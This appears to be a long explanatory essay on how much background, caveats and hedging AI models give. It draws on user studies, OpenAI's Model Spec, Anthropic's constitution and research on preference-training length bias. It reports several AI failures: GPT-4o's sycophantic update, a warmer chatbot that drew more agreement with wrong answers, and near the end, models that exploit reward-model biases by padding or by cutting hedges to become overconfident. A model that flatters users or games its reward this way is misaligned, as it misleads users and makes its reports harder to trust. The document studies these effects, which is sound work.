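Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested what happens when an answer looks right but is wrong. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, where the better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences and gave no links.

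People took an average of 1.6 minutes to decide with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with ordinary search. On the first four pairs of vehicles, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The fifth pair included the Toyota 4Runner, and the tool tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using ordinary search.

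Nobody who got a wrong figure asked the tool again. Many of the people who chose correctly had simply worded their queries in a way that produced the right figure. Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable. People enjoyed the AI tool more, rating it 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for ordinary search.

Someone who only wants a fact can still save time overall by using the AI tool. Suppose a wrong decision wastes an hour, like the wrong tax date in the earlier examples. The tool saves 1.8 minutes each time, and when it errs, its users are 46 percentage points more likely to choose wrongly. It then saves more time than the extra mistakes waste, as long as it errs less than about one time in 15. Current models would probably get most car measurements right, so the experiment is better evidence of what people do with a wrong figure than of how often they would see one.

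In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues marked doubtful measurements in red. They used GPT-3, which assigns a probability to each word or number it writes, and treated a measurement as doubtful if its probability was 50% or less. On the pair that the tool tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without the marks and 53% with them. When green marks were added for the more certain figures, 58% chose correctly, but with only about 40 people in each group, the difference between 53% and 58% could easily be chance.

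People who saw the marks checked more often when the tool was likely to be wrong, a difference that a hedge on every answer could not have produced. Among those who asked the tool for the whole comparison at once, 5 of 24 followed up on a pair for which it was usually right, and 15 of 31 followed up on a pair for which it was often wrong.

However, the experiment unusually favored people who checked. The researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the difficult pair, so anyone who asked again got the right figures. They had also picked a mistake to which the model assigned a low probability. Outside an experiment, a model can repeat its mistake when asked again, or assign it a high probability the first time.

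### Who checks

Spatharioti and colleagues gave each person only one tool. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with both a chatbot and a button below it that opened Google. The chatbot was wrong on about half the questions, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

Most people either always checked or never did, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visiting none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have affected it. They detected no difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers.

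Visiting websites didn't measurably improve accuracy either, though consulting other AI tools did. The choice of questions may explain this, since the researchers looked for ones where web pages conflict or only partly fit the question, such as which country has the most forest per person. A tax date is easier to check because one official page gives the answer.

Half of the participants got the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" This style added no background, but people agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often. They also seemed to agree more often with its right answers, but that difference could be chance.

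These participants probably checked more than they would at home, because they knew the extension was recording them and saw a search button below every answer. The largest body of evidence on everyday use comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which analyzed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. The pairs came from two collections of conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release.

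In about three-quarters of the pairs, the assistant's reply contained a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked. Users questioned 28.7% of those replies, either by asking for support, as in "What is your source?", or by disputing the answer.

The 71% of users counted as accepting an answer did not necessarily believe it without checking. The logs don't record clicks on links or visits to other sites, so a user who looks up a tax date on the IRS page and comes back satisfied counts as having accepted the answer. The analysis also excludes replies the user didn't respond to, so a person who asks for a tax date, reads it and leaves isn't in the data, whether or not they checked it. The logs also don't show whether users who objected were right.

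Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least about 71% of replies. This resembles the split between people who always check and people who never do, but the subject also mattered. Conversations about technical problems were nearly three times as likely as those about writing to fall into that tenth, and a user whose code fails to run learns of the problem without having to be sceptical.

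Hedges had little connection with whether users checked a reply. When a reply contained a hedge, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 4% higher. The link with checking was stronger in technical conversations, but even there the hedges may not have caused it, because assistants probably hedge more on hard questions, which users have more reason to check anyway.

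### Whether links help

An assistant can mention a source without giving the reader anything to open. Biswas and Lin found language that invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the replies, but a written-out web address in only 1.33%. Their word search also picked up some phrases that weren't appeals to authority. After correcting for this with a small hand-checked sample, they estimated the share at closer to 21%, still about 16 times the share with an address.

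Users may have seen more sources than these figures include, because some assistants show sources in buttons or panels that are sometimes lost when a conversation is exported. The difference between naming a source and linking to it still matters when judging replies. "According to the IRS, 15 April" sounds better supported than "15 April", but a reader still has to search for the page to check it. A test that gives credit for naming an authority will reward assistants for sounding well sourced, even when their answers are no easier to check.

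People seldom open the links a chatbot gives them. The chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* supplied working links, but only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited came from those links. Most participants who checked an answer ran their own search, which may be sensible, since a page the chatbot picked is likely to agree with it. Links can still have some effect when people don't click them. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, sources reduced overreliance even though most people never opened one.

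A link can be worth including even if few readers open it. With the earlier figures for the tax date, checking is worth about three minutes of a reader's time, but searching takes five. A link to the exact page might cut the search to one minute, for a net saving of two minutes on average. If only one reader in 20 opens the link, it saves an average of six seconds per reader, which is more time than the others need to skip over it.

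A link makes an answer easier to check only if the linked page states the answer. A link to the IRS home page saves the reader almost no work, and a link to a page about a different deadline could make a wrong date look confirmed.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who can't or don't want to check an answer can still decline to rely on it. In 2026, news outlets reported that AI makes them less willing to do so, under headlines such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. These reports covered research in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026).

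The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people, asking each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers had chosen details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask the AI. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%. Search engines now show many people AI answers this way.

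In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and did neither if they declined to answer. In two of these, the researchers also reminded people of the rule at every question. The table shows the results of one of those two, in which people could choose whether to ask the AI.

| With money at stake | No AI | AI available |
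|---|---|---|
| Right | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 32% | 76% |
| Declined | 41% | 8% |

Over six questions, people without the AI lost an average of about 3 cents and people with it about 36 cents. Money made the AI's users somewhat more careful. When no money was at stake, they declined only 2% of the time, were right 11% of the time, and asked for the AI's advice more often.

People with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone. They were also more confident in the one experiment that measured confidence, rating theirs at 76 out of 100 when nothing was at stake, compared with 30 for people without the AI.

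However, the drop in accuracy depends entirely on which questions were chosen. If the assistant were right nine times out of ten, people who answered instead of declining would usually be better off. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. The result matters most for questions that an assistant can't answer. If it guesses, few readers will decline the guess, so the assistant itself has to say "I couldn't find this".

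### Reading a summary instead of the sources

In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun studied people who were trying to learn about a subject. They argue that people who read an AI summary develop shallower knowledge than people who work through web links, even when the core facts are the same, according to the abstract quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

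*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They read about it using either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote the advice.

That comparison can't separate the effect of a summary from the effect of its content, because Google and ChatGPT may have supplied different facts. In the second experiment, 1,979 people each typed one query and got the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. In the third, people used either Google's ordinary results or its AI Overview, so the company's name couldn't explain any difference.

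People who read AI summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into the advice they wrote, which was shorter and more like everyone else's. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,501 evaluators, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy. The differences remained when the summaries included live web links.

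Yun's explanation, in a news item from his university, NMSU, is that searching makes people compare sources and put the information together themselves, while an AI summary does that for them. That would also explain why adding links to a summary doesn't help, since the work is already done when the reader reaches them.

None of the measures Hedrih describes tests whether people remembered the facts or got them right. Participants' pay also didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with a real garden or a real friend might have read a summary more carefully. The results apply best to someone who has to explain a subject or put it into practice. Someone who wants a filing date asks so that they can spend less time and learn fewer new things.

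Other research finds that AI can help people learn. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025, which all found that students who used language models tended to do better on measures of achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 trials of personalized learning aids, with 955 students in total. The average gain was about half a standard deviation, which puts the average student with an aid ahead of roughly 70% of students without one. But results varied so much between trials that the next one could plausibly find anything from serious harm to a very large benefit, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

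These findings don't contradict Melumad and Yun's. A tool built for teaching can set exercises and respond to a student's mistakes, whereas a summary only gives them the finished product. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison, between learning through a language model and learning through search. People had richer exchanges with the model but didn't learn more overall. But with only 20 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

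### Telling and asking

If people learn less because the assistant does the work, an assistant that asks questions might teach them more than one that gives answers. The best-known evidence comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks.

In each of three sessions, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people of the right answer, and had already removed the items it got wrong.

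Discussing an item with the chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. When they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, they were 15 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was in recognizing fakes.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* compares this to GPS weakening people's navigation skills, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than that comparison suggests. Each session began with a test before anyone had used the chatbot, and those scores fell by only 7 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. If people had lost the skill, they should have done clearly worse on that test too. They may have done worse after the discussions because they were tired or still in the habit of leaving the work to the chatbot. The study can't separate these explanations because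 it had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot.

The results give good reason to doubt that people learned much. On the opening test, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-point fall to a gain of about 2 points. People took the last of these tests after two sessions with a chatbot that had the right answers, so those sessions probably did little or nothing to improve their unaided judgement. Even so, about a quarter of the participants started out sceptical of the chatbot but came to believe that it was teaching them.

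Danry told MIT News that an AI that tells people the answer is more likely to make them rely on it, while one that asks questions is better at getting them to learn. This is plausible, but everyone in the study used the same chatbot, so it didn't directly compare the two kinds. The researchers had a language model label the chatbot's strategies in different conversations, then looked for correlations with accuracy.

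Guiding questions correlated with better unaided detection of fakes afterwards (0.29), but this was barely statistically significant. The researchers had defined 21 strategies, so we would expect about one to reach significance by chance. Guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before they used the chatbot in each session, so people who were already good at spotting fakes may have had conversations that invited more questions. When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, they tended to do worse afterwards, and this correlation (−0.42) was stronger than the 0.29 for guiding questions.

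For the trainee bookkeeper, a guiding question is still worth trying, because it has them practise the step they want to learn. The assistant could reply, "Returns are due on the 15th of the fourth month after the tax year ends. What date does that give for a year ending on 30 June?" If the bookkeeper counts June as the first month and answers "15 September", the assistant can point out the mistake.

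The same reply would be poor for someone with a return to file. It takes longer to use than "15 October", and a filer who made that slip and closed the window would leave with the wrong date. When the assistant can't tell from the question which kind of user is asking, it should give the date. A bookkeeper who wants practice is more likely to know to ask for it than a filer is to notice their own counting mistake.

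## Writing the default into instructions and settings

A default is what an assistant does until someone asks for something else. An assistant that gives the date unless the user asks for practice is following one. Developers write defaults down so that they can train models to follow them and check whether they do. OpenAI publishes its defaults in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The version dated 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) has rules for most kinds of background, with short examples of replies that follow or break them.

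### When to explain

OpenAI wants a question to get a direct answer rather than a list of facts. If a user asks for the capital of France, "Paris is the capital of France" is acceptable, but a reply that covers France's location, history and cuisine before naming Paris is not.

For some questions, a direct answer alone is also not enough. If a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, the model should say there are probably about 100 and then give its assumptions. OpenAI counts giving the estimate without the assumptions as a violation. Putting the reasoning before the number is only a minor fault, and on hard problems it is better if the model can't reason in hidden text first.

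The rule is to give reasons "when appropriate", which leaves the choice to the model. The examples are more useful. Few people need reasons to accept the answer "Paris", but the estimate of 100 piano tuners assumes that each one services 500 pianos a year. A reader who knows that the real figure is 1,000 can halve the estimate, but only if the reply states that assumption. Anyone can look up the tax date, "15 April", so the reply doesn't need to include the IRS's reasons for it, but it does need to say "in the US".

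### When to guess

OpenAI asks the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and usually to attempt an answer. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. OpenAI considers it a violation for the model to ask "New York or Minnesota?" before answering.

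But when a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, the model should ask which of three teams they mean, unless it remembers which one they support. Answering about the San Francisco Giants without asking is a violation, even though the reply names the team. OpenAI objects that the model guessed "without any context", but the Rochester reply was also a guess without context. The Rochester reply does invite a correction, and under the rule an assumption the user can correct may be better than a trivial question. But a reply about the Giants could invite a correction too, and OpenAI doesn't explain why asking is better in that case.

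Guessing takes less time in both cases if we use the earlier tax figures. Even if the assistant guessed the right Giants team only a third of the time, naming the team and waiting for corrections would take about 0.4 minutes on average, compared with 0.5 for asking everyone. This estimate leaves out the time users need to notice that a long list of players is for the wrong team, which might be OpenAI's reason for asking.

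### When to admit doubt

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It should be more explicit when it has more doubt or when a mistake would do more harm.

The rule doesn't settle whether "would" or "should" matters more when they conflict. Telling people "I'm 95% sure" of the tax date would send some of them to the IRS page, although at those odds checking takes more time than it saves. In the medical experiment described earlier, nearly half of the participants went along with wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure", a hedge that should have influenced them but didn't.

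OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

One of its examples uses MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a program computes from text. A model that knows the hash of "hello" should just give it, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. If the model doesn't know the hash of "gremlin", it should recommend a tool that can compute it.

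A model can't apply the ranking directly, because it has to answer without certainty that it's right. Whether to hedge also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Under the earlier figures for the tax date, a hedge is worth adding when the chance of error is above one in 12.

The same figures show why "no answer" can deserve to rank above a hedged wrong one. Readers who look up the date spend 5 minutes whether or not the assistant offers a guess. Readers who ignore the hedge lose more than 5 minutes on average once the chance of error exceeds one in 12. So whenever a hedge is worth adding to the tax date, "I couldn't confirm it, so check the IRS page" is at least as good as a hedged guess. A guess is more useful when the reader has nowhere to look, as with the piano tuners.

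### When to be brief

OpenAI gives reasons for both longer and shorter replies. Longer ones can be more informative and educational, and a complete email is more useful than half of one. But models can produce only so much text per message, and redundant text wastes readers' time and developers' money, since developers generally pay by the token. OpenAI also has a rule that answers should be short for simple factual questions and longer for complicated topics, such as how a small claims court works. "When is my tax return due?" is a simple factual question about a complicated topic, so both parts of the rule apply to it.

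OpenAI also says the model should avoid "excessive hedging" such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", along with general disclaimers and reminders that it is an AI. But it faults a model that writes a poem to a strict syllable count, is very unsure of the count, and doesn't suggest checking it. The two rules are consistent if hedging is "excessive" only when the reader can't act on it, but OpenAI doesn't define it that way.

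The right amount of background also depends on whether a person will read the reply. In one pair of examples, the model is asked to label the data types in code that contains a bug. When a developer asks for the code alone, the model should add the labels and leave the bug in place without mentioning it. In a chat, it should make the same edit and point out the bug. A program that expects only code can't use the warning and might fail because of it.

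When rules conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one with more authority. Guidelines, which include the rules on direct answers, assumptions, uncertainty and hedging, have the least authority, and context alone can override them. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. One user-level rule forbids misleading people, including by withholding facts that would materially change their understanding, so the model has more reason to include the warning that an extension doesn't cover payment than to include an ordinary explanation. But the rule about short answers to simple questions is also user-level, so authority doesn't settle every conflict.

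### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI replaced this text a year later. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that smarter models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer.

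This matters for background because OpenAI had filed several of its rules under style.

| Rule in October 2025 | Where it stood | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly, then explain when appropriate | Style | OpenAI retired most detailed style guidance |
| Balance thoroughness against length | Style | As above |
| Avoid excessive hedging and disclaimers | Style | As above |
| Mention uncertainty that would or should change behavior | Honesty | Being truthful about uncertainty is part of one of the five values |
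| Ask, guess or state an assumption | Honesty | The model should clarify as needed and cover several readings if possible |

The first three rules have lost the most support, though parts of them may remain. The change may be smaller in practice than it looks. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and effect. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

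Some of the new guidance supports adding background. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider how the user might respond to "relevant information" and "overlooked consequences", without deciding for them. For example, if a taxpayer thinks a filing extension also extends the payment deadline, the assistant should point out that it doesn't and let the taxpayer decide when to pay.

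The advice on memory is harder to apply. Mowshowitz summarizes it as using information about the user "silently or naturally" where possible. For the tax date, the reply should mention the user's filing country naturally rather than use it silently, as in the earlier "Since you file in the US, 15 April".

Choosing a style based on what users prefer has a similar weakness, since people can prefer replies that help them less. In the same medical experiment, first-person hedges helped participants answer more questions correctly but made them less willing to use the system again.

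Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. The Rochester and Giants examples are more useful because they are so alike. Anyone who tries to explain why the right replies differ soon finds where the rule is unclear.

### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a constitution for its models that relies more on judgment. Under it, Claude should share relevant information by default unless other considerations outweigh this, such as the information being too little use or posing a risk to other people. The constitution also lists needless caveats among the familiar failures of an overcautious assistant.

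"Useful enough" is close to the earlier rule that the benefit of an addition should outweigh the effort of reading it, but without any numbers. In the tax date example, an assistant following this standard would probably keep the warning about payment and drop "AI can make mistakes". Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update may have widened the gap.

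### Rules and judgment

Rules make an assistant more predictable. A company that builds a tax service on someone else's model needs to know whether the replies will name a country. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written seven months before the update, OpenAI argues that published rules help people tell a bug from intended behavior and give testers a list of things to measure.

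OpenAI also argues that "be helpful and safe" is not enough guidance even for a very intelligent model, because intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another, and people can't debate a specific choice if nobody has written it down. One such choice is whether to add background that takes every reader three seconds to read but saves a few of them an hour.

But rules fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. "Give short answers to simple factual questions" produces the misleading "15 October" for a taxpayer with an extension. A rule about tax extensions would fix that answer, but not the one about Sam, the associate professor without tenure. Rules also go out of date. OpenAI used to advise models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but now finds that they learn this on their own through reinforcement learning, training that rewards good results. It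 also accepts that explicit rules won't capture everything, and says that skills such as communicating uncertainty well will matter more.

A rule works well for background that nearly every answer of a certain kind needs, such as the country a tax deadline applies to. Choosing a caveat takes judgment, because the right one depends on what the user is likely to get wrong. A rule can still help if it includes its reason. For example, a model told "Mention payment, because people assume an extension covers it" can apply that reason to other deadlines.

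Neither approach guarantees the behavior. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this. When OpenAI tested its models against its Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers also have little outside help with writing such documents.

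### Settings and standing instructions

Users and developers can change the default in several ways, most of which control something other than background.

| Control | Who sets it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | Developer | The point at which the reply has to stop |
| Verbosity setting | Developer | How long replies tend to be |
| Style preset | User | Tone, warmth and use of emoji |
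| Standing instruction | Either | Whatever the words ask for |

A token limit is the crudest setting because it can cut a reply off mid-sentence. OpenAI therefore tells the model about the limit so that it can plan for it, for example by sending a long file in parts. The verbosity setting that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025 can be low, medium or high. It affects length but doesn't specify what to leave out, so a low setting might remove a greeting or the only useful caveat.

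ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone and adjust warmth and emoji, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*. These settings may affect what people believe, even though they add no background. In the experiment where a chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", people agreed with its wrong answers more often than with the same answers in a plainer style.

A standing instruction, such as "be concise", applies to every conversation. It can be much more precise than a setting, but its effect depends on the default it modifies. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long replies. A user who had written "be concise" to shorten the older version's replies might now get shorter replies than they wanted from the same instruction.

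Developers' instructions take priority over users' in OpenAI's system. If a tax company tells the model to answer in one sentence, a customer who asks for the full reasoning may not get it. A developer who wants short replies only as a default can add "unless the user asks for more".

### What should survive "be concise"

"Be concise" doesn't specify which words to cut, and it can make some models give wrong answers more often. The assistant should cut pleasantries and general disclaimers first, then framing and explanations the reader hasn't asked for. It should still state any assumption behind the answer that is wrong for many users, any caveat that would change what the reader does, and any doubt large enough to justify checking.

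Qualifiers like "in the US" usually take few words, and cutting this one would waste far more of readers' time than it saves. OpenAI's levels of authority also support keeping the warning about payment, because a request for brevity can override a guideline about explanations but doesn't explicitly permit the assistant to mislead.

A request for an exact format is harder to satisfy. OpenAI wants the model to give the best answer it can within the format, even if a better one wouldn't fit. The assistant can still reply "15 April (US)" to a person who asks for "just the date", but if a calendar program needs only a date, the developer should add a separate field for the country.

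A developer of a tax assistant might write:

> Start with the answer, and name the country it applies to in the same sentence. If many people asking could otherwise pay late, file late or lose money, add a caveat that tells them what to do. If you searched for the answer and couldn't confirm it, say so and link to the official page. Leave out greetings, general disclaimers and rules that few people asking would need. Explain your reasoning if the user asks, or if the answer is an estimate they could correct. If the user wants a shorter reply, cut explanations first, but keep the country, any caveat that would change what they do, and any warning that you couldn't confirm the answer.

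With this instruction, the assistant should give replies like these.

| Question | Reply |
|---|---|
| "When is my tax return due?" | "In the US, 15 April. An extension gives you more time to file, not more time to pay." |
| The same question from a user who wants short replies | "In the US, 15 April. Extensions don't cover payment." |
| "I have an extension. When is my return due now?", asked in June | "In the US, 15 October. But the tax was due on 15 April, so if you haven't paid, pay as soon as you can." |

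The instruction still leaves "many" and "few" to the model's judgment. The developer could replace them with a list of caveats for the most common questions, which would be easier to test but wouldn't cover unusual questions. The sentence about searching is more concrete than "say if you're unsure" because a model's stated confidence can reflect its commitment to an answer more than the answer's accuracy. A developer can check the search record to see whether the model found a page that gives the date.

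## How preference training changes the amount of background

When a developer tells a model to "leave out general disclaimers", the model already has habits, many of which come from preference training. If the raters who compare replies even slightly prefer some feature, training can magnify that preference, whether or not the feature helps the user.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually fit the reward model to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. If two replies have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a rater picks the first is

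*P* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its scores make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

Now suppose one reply covers the date, the country and the payment caveat in 60 words, and raters who ignored length would score its quality at 1.0. The other reply covers the same points in 260 words, and the padding lowers its quality to 0.6. If raters judged only quality, they would pick the short reply about 60% of the time. But suppose they also take length as a sign of care, which adds half a point to a reply's score for every 100 words.

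| | Short reply | Padded reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 60 | 260 |
| Quality | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Added for length | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Score | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The padded reply scores 0.6 points higher, so raters pick it about 65% of the time. Its 200 extra words add a full point, so it would still score higher even if the padding lowered its quality by almost a full point.

A 65% preference sounds mild, but training pushes the assistant towards high scores and doesn't preserve the proportions in which raters chose. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In theory, the trained model then writes each reply with a probability proportional to

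starting probability × exp(score / *β*)

where *β* is the strength of that penalty. If the starting model wrote the two replies equally often and *β* is 1, the trained model writes the padded one 65% of the time, just as raters picked it. If *β* is 0.2, it writes the padded one 95% of the time, and at 0.04 practically always. Real training stops short of this end point, and reward models use different scales, so the exact figures mean little. But more than a third of the raters wanted the short reply, and hardly any users would get it.

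### How length came to stand in for quality

By 2023, several research groups had noticed that preference training made replies longer, and most had treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the added length accounted for much of the apparent improvement. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time, on three collections of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and machine-made choices between conversational replies. Replies grew longer in all three cases, and on the general questions the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

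The researchers then compared replies of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward score remained on the general questions, compared with 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions.

Next, they replaced the reward model with a rule that scored each reply only on how close it came to a target length. Judge models compared the trained model's replies with the starting model's. The table shows how often the trained model won.

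| | Ordinary reward model | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% |

The judges may have had a length bias of their own, but that can't fully explain the results. On the general questions, the model trained with the length rule averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as the model trained in the ordinary way. The longest of eight replies from the starting model averaged 141 tokens, yet won just 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting kept the model from repeating itself, so it had to add description to make its replies longer. Some of the added words were therefore probably real background. The results still reflect badly on the reward models, which did hardly any better than a rule that scored only length.

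The longer reply was preferred in only 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the collection. Yet when the reward models scored several replies to the same question, the correlation between score and length was between 0.55 and 0.72. The models seem to have learned little from most pairs, since their predictions on those pairs stayed close to chance. In most of the pairs they came to predict with high confidence, the longer reply had won, and most of their confident errors were also predictions that the longer reply would win.

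### Length in newer training

Preference training still makes newer models' replies longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On a set of difficult chat prompts called Arena-Hard-Auto, ordinary preference training raised the model's score from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled its average reply from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. On AlpacaEval, another set of prompts, it lengthened the smaller Qwen3-4B's replies from 737 tokens to 1,993 and lowered its score from 40.1 to 33.9.

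The researchers used a kind of training in which the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Subtracting a length penalty from each score is the obvious way to control length, but it lets the model raise its score by shortening a reply regardless of its quality. Replies shrank rapidly and got much worse at every penalty strength the researchers tried.

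Their method, group relative reward rescaling, multiplies the score instead of subtracting from it. The multiplier is

1 / (1 + *α* × length / average length in the group)

where *α* sets how much length matters. A worthless reply has a score near zero and keeps it however short it gets, so brevity pays only when the reply is good. And since the multiplier compares each reply with others to the same prompt, a question that needs a long answer can still get one.

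Li and colleagues first convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the score of a reference reply. In the tax example, if the reference scored 1.6, the short reply would get 0.43 and the padded one 0.57. With an average length of 160 words and *α* at 0.33, the value the researchers settled on, the multipliers are 0.89 and 0.65, and the final scores are 0.38 and 0.37. The short reply now scores slightly higher, even though the reward model is as biased as before.

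With rescaling, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,178 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, almost exactly its length before training, and scored 92.8, slightly better than with ordinary training. The researchers argue that ordinary training does worse because a long reply spreads the training signal over many words that contributed nothing. When they raised *α* to 1, replies became much shorter but were little better than the starting model's.

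Some newer reward models are instead biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct one. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. An unbiased model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often at either length. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

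This seems to conflict with the doubling in Qwen3-8B's replies, because the reward model behind it, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is one of the newer five. But on a broader set of prompts, Fein and colleagues found that this model's scores still rose somewhat with length, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the oldest model. A likely reason is that additions to a chat reply can raise its score, while padding the answer to a maths problem only makes it harder to follow. A reward model can therefore be biased against length on one kind of question and towards it on another, so a developer who tests it only on maths could correct it in the wrong direction.

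### Correcting one bias can feed another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used the same Skywork reward model to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They subtracted a length penalty of varying strength from the reward model's scores and repeated the training four times at each strength.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
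| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Open-ended factual questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made replies shorter, as intended. But the model also became more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty had barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those would have missed these problems.

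This is called reward bias substitution. A length penalty removes the reward for padding, but the model can still raise its score in other ways. Cutting hedges is an easy one because it shortens the answer and reward models tend to score hedges lower.

The loss of accuracy may instead come simply from shorter answers. In the Phare tests, an instruction to be brief made many models worse at resisting false claims. A model that learns brevity from a penalty may similarly lose words it was using to work out the answer. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

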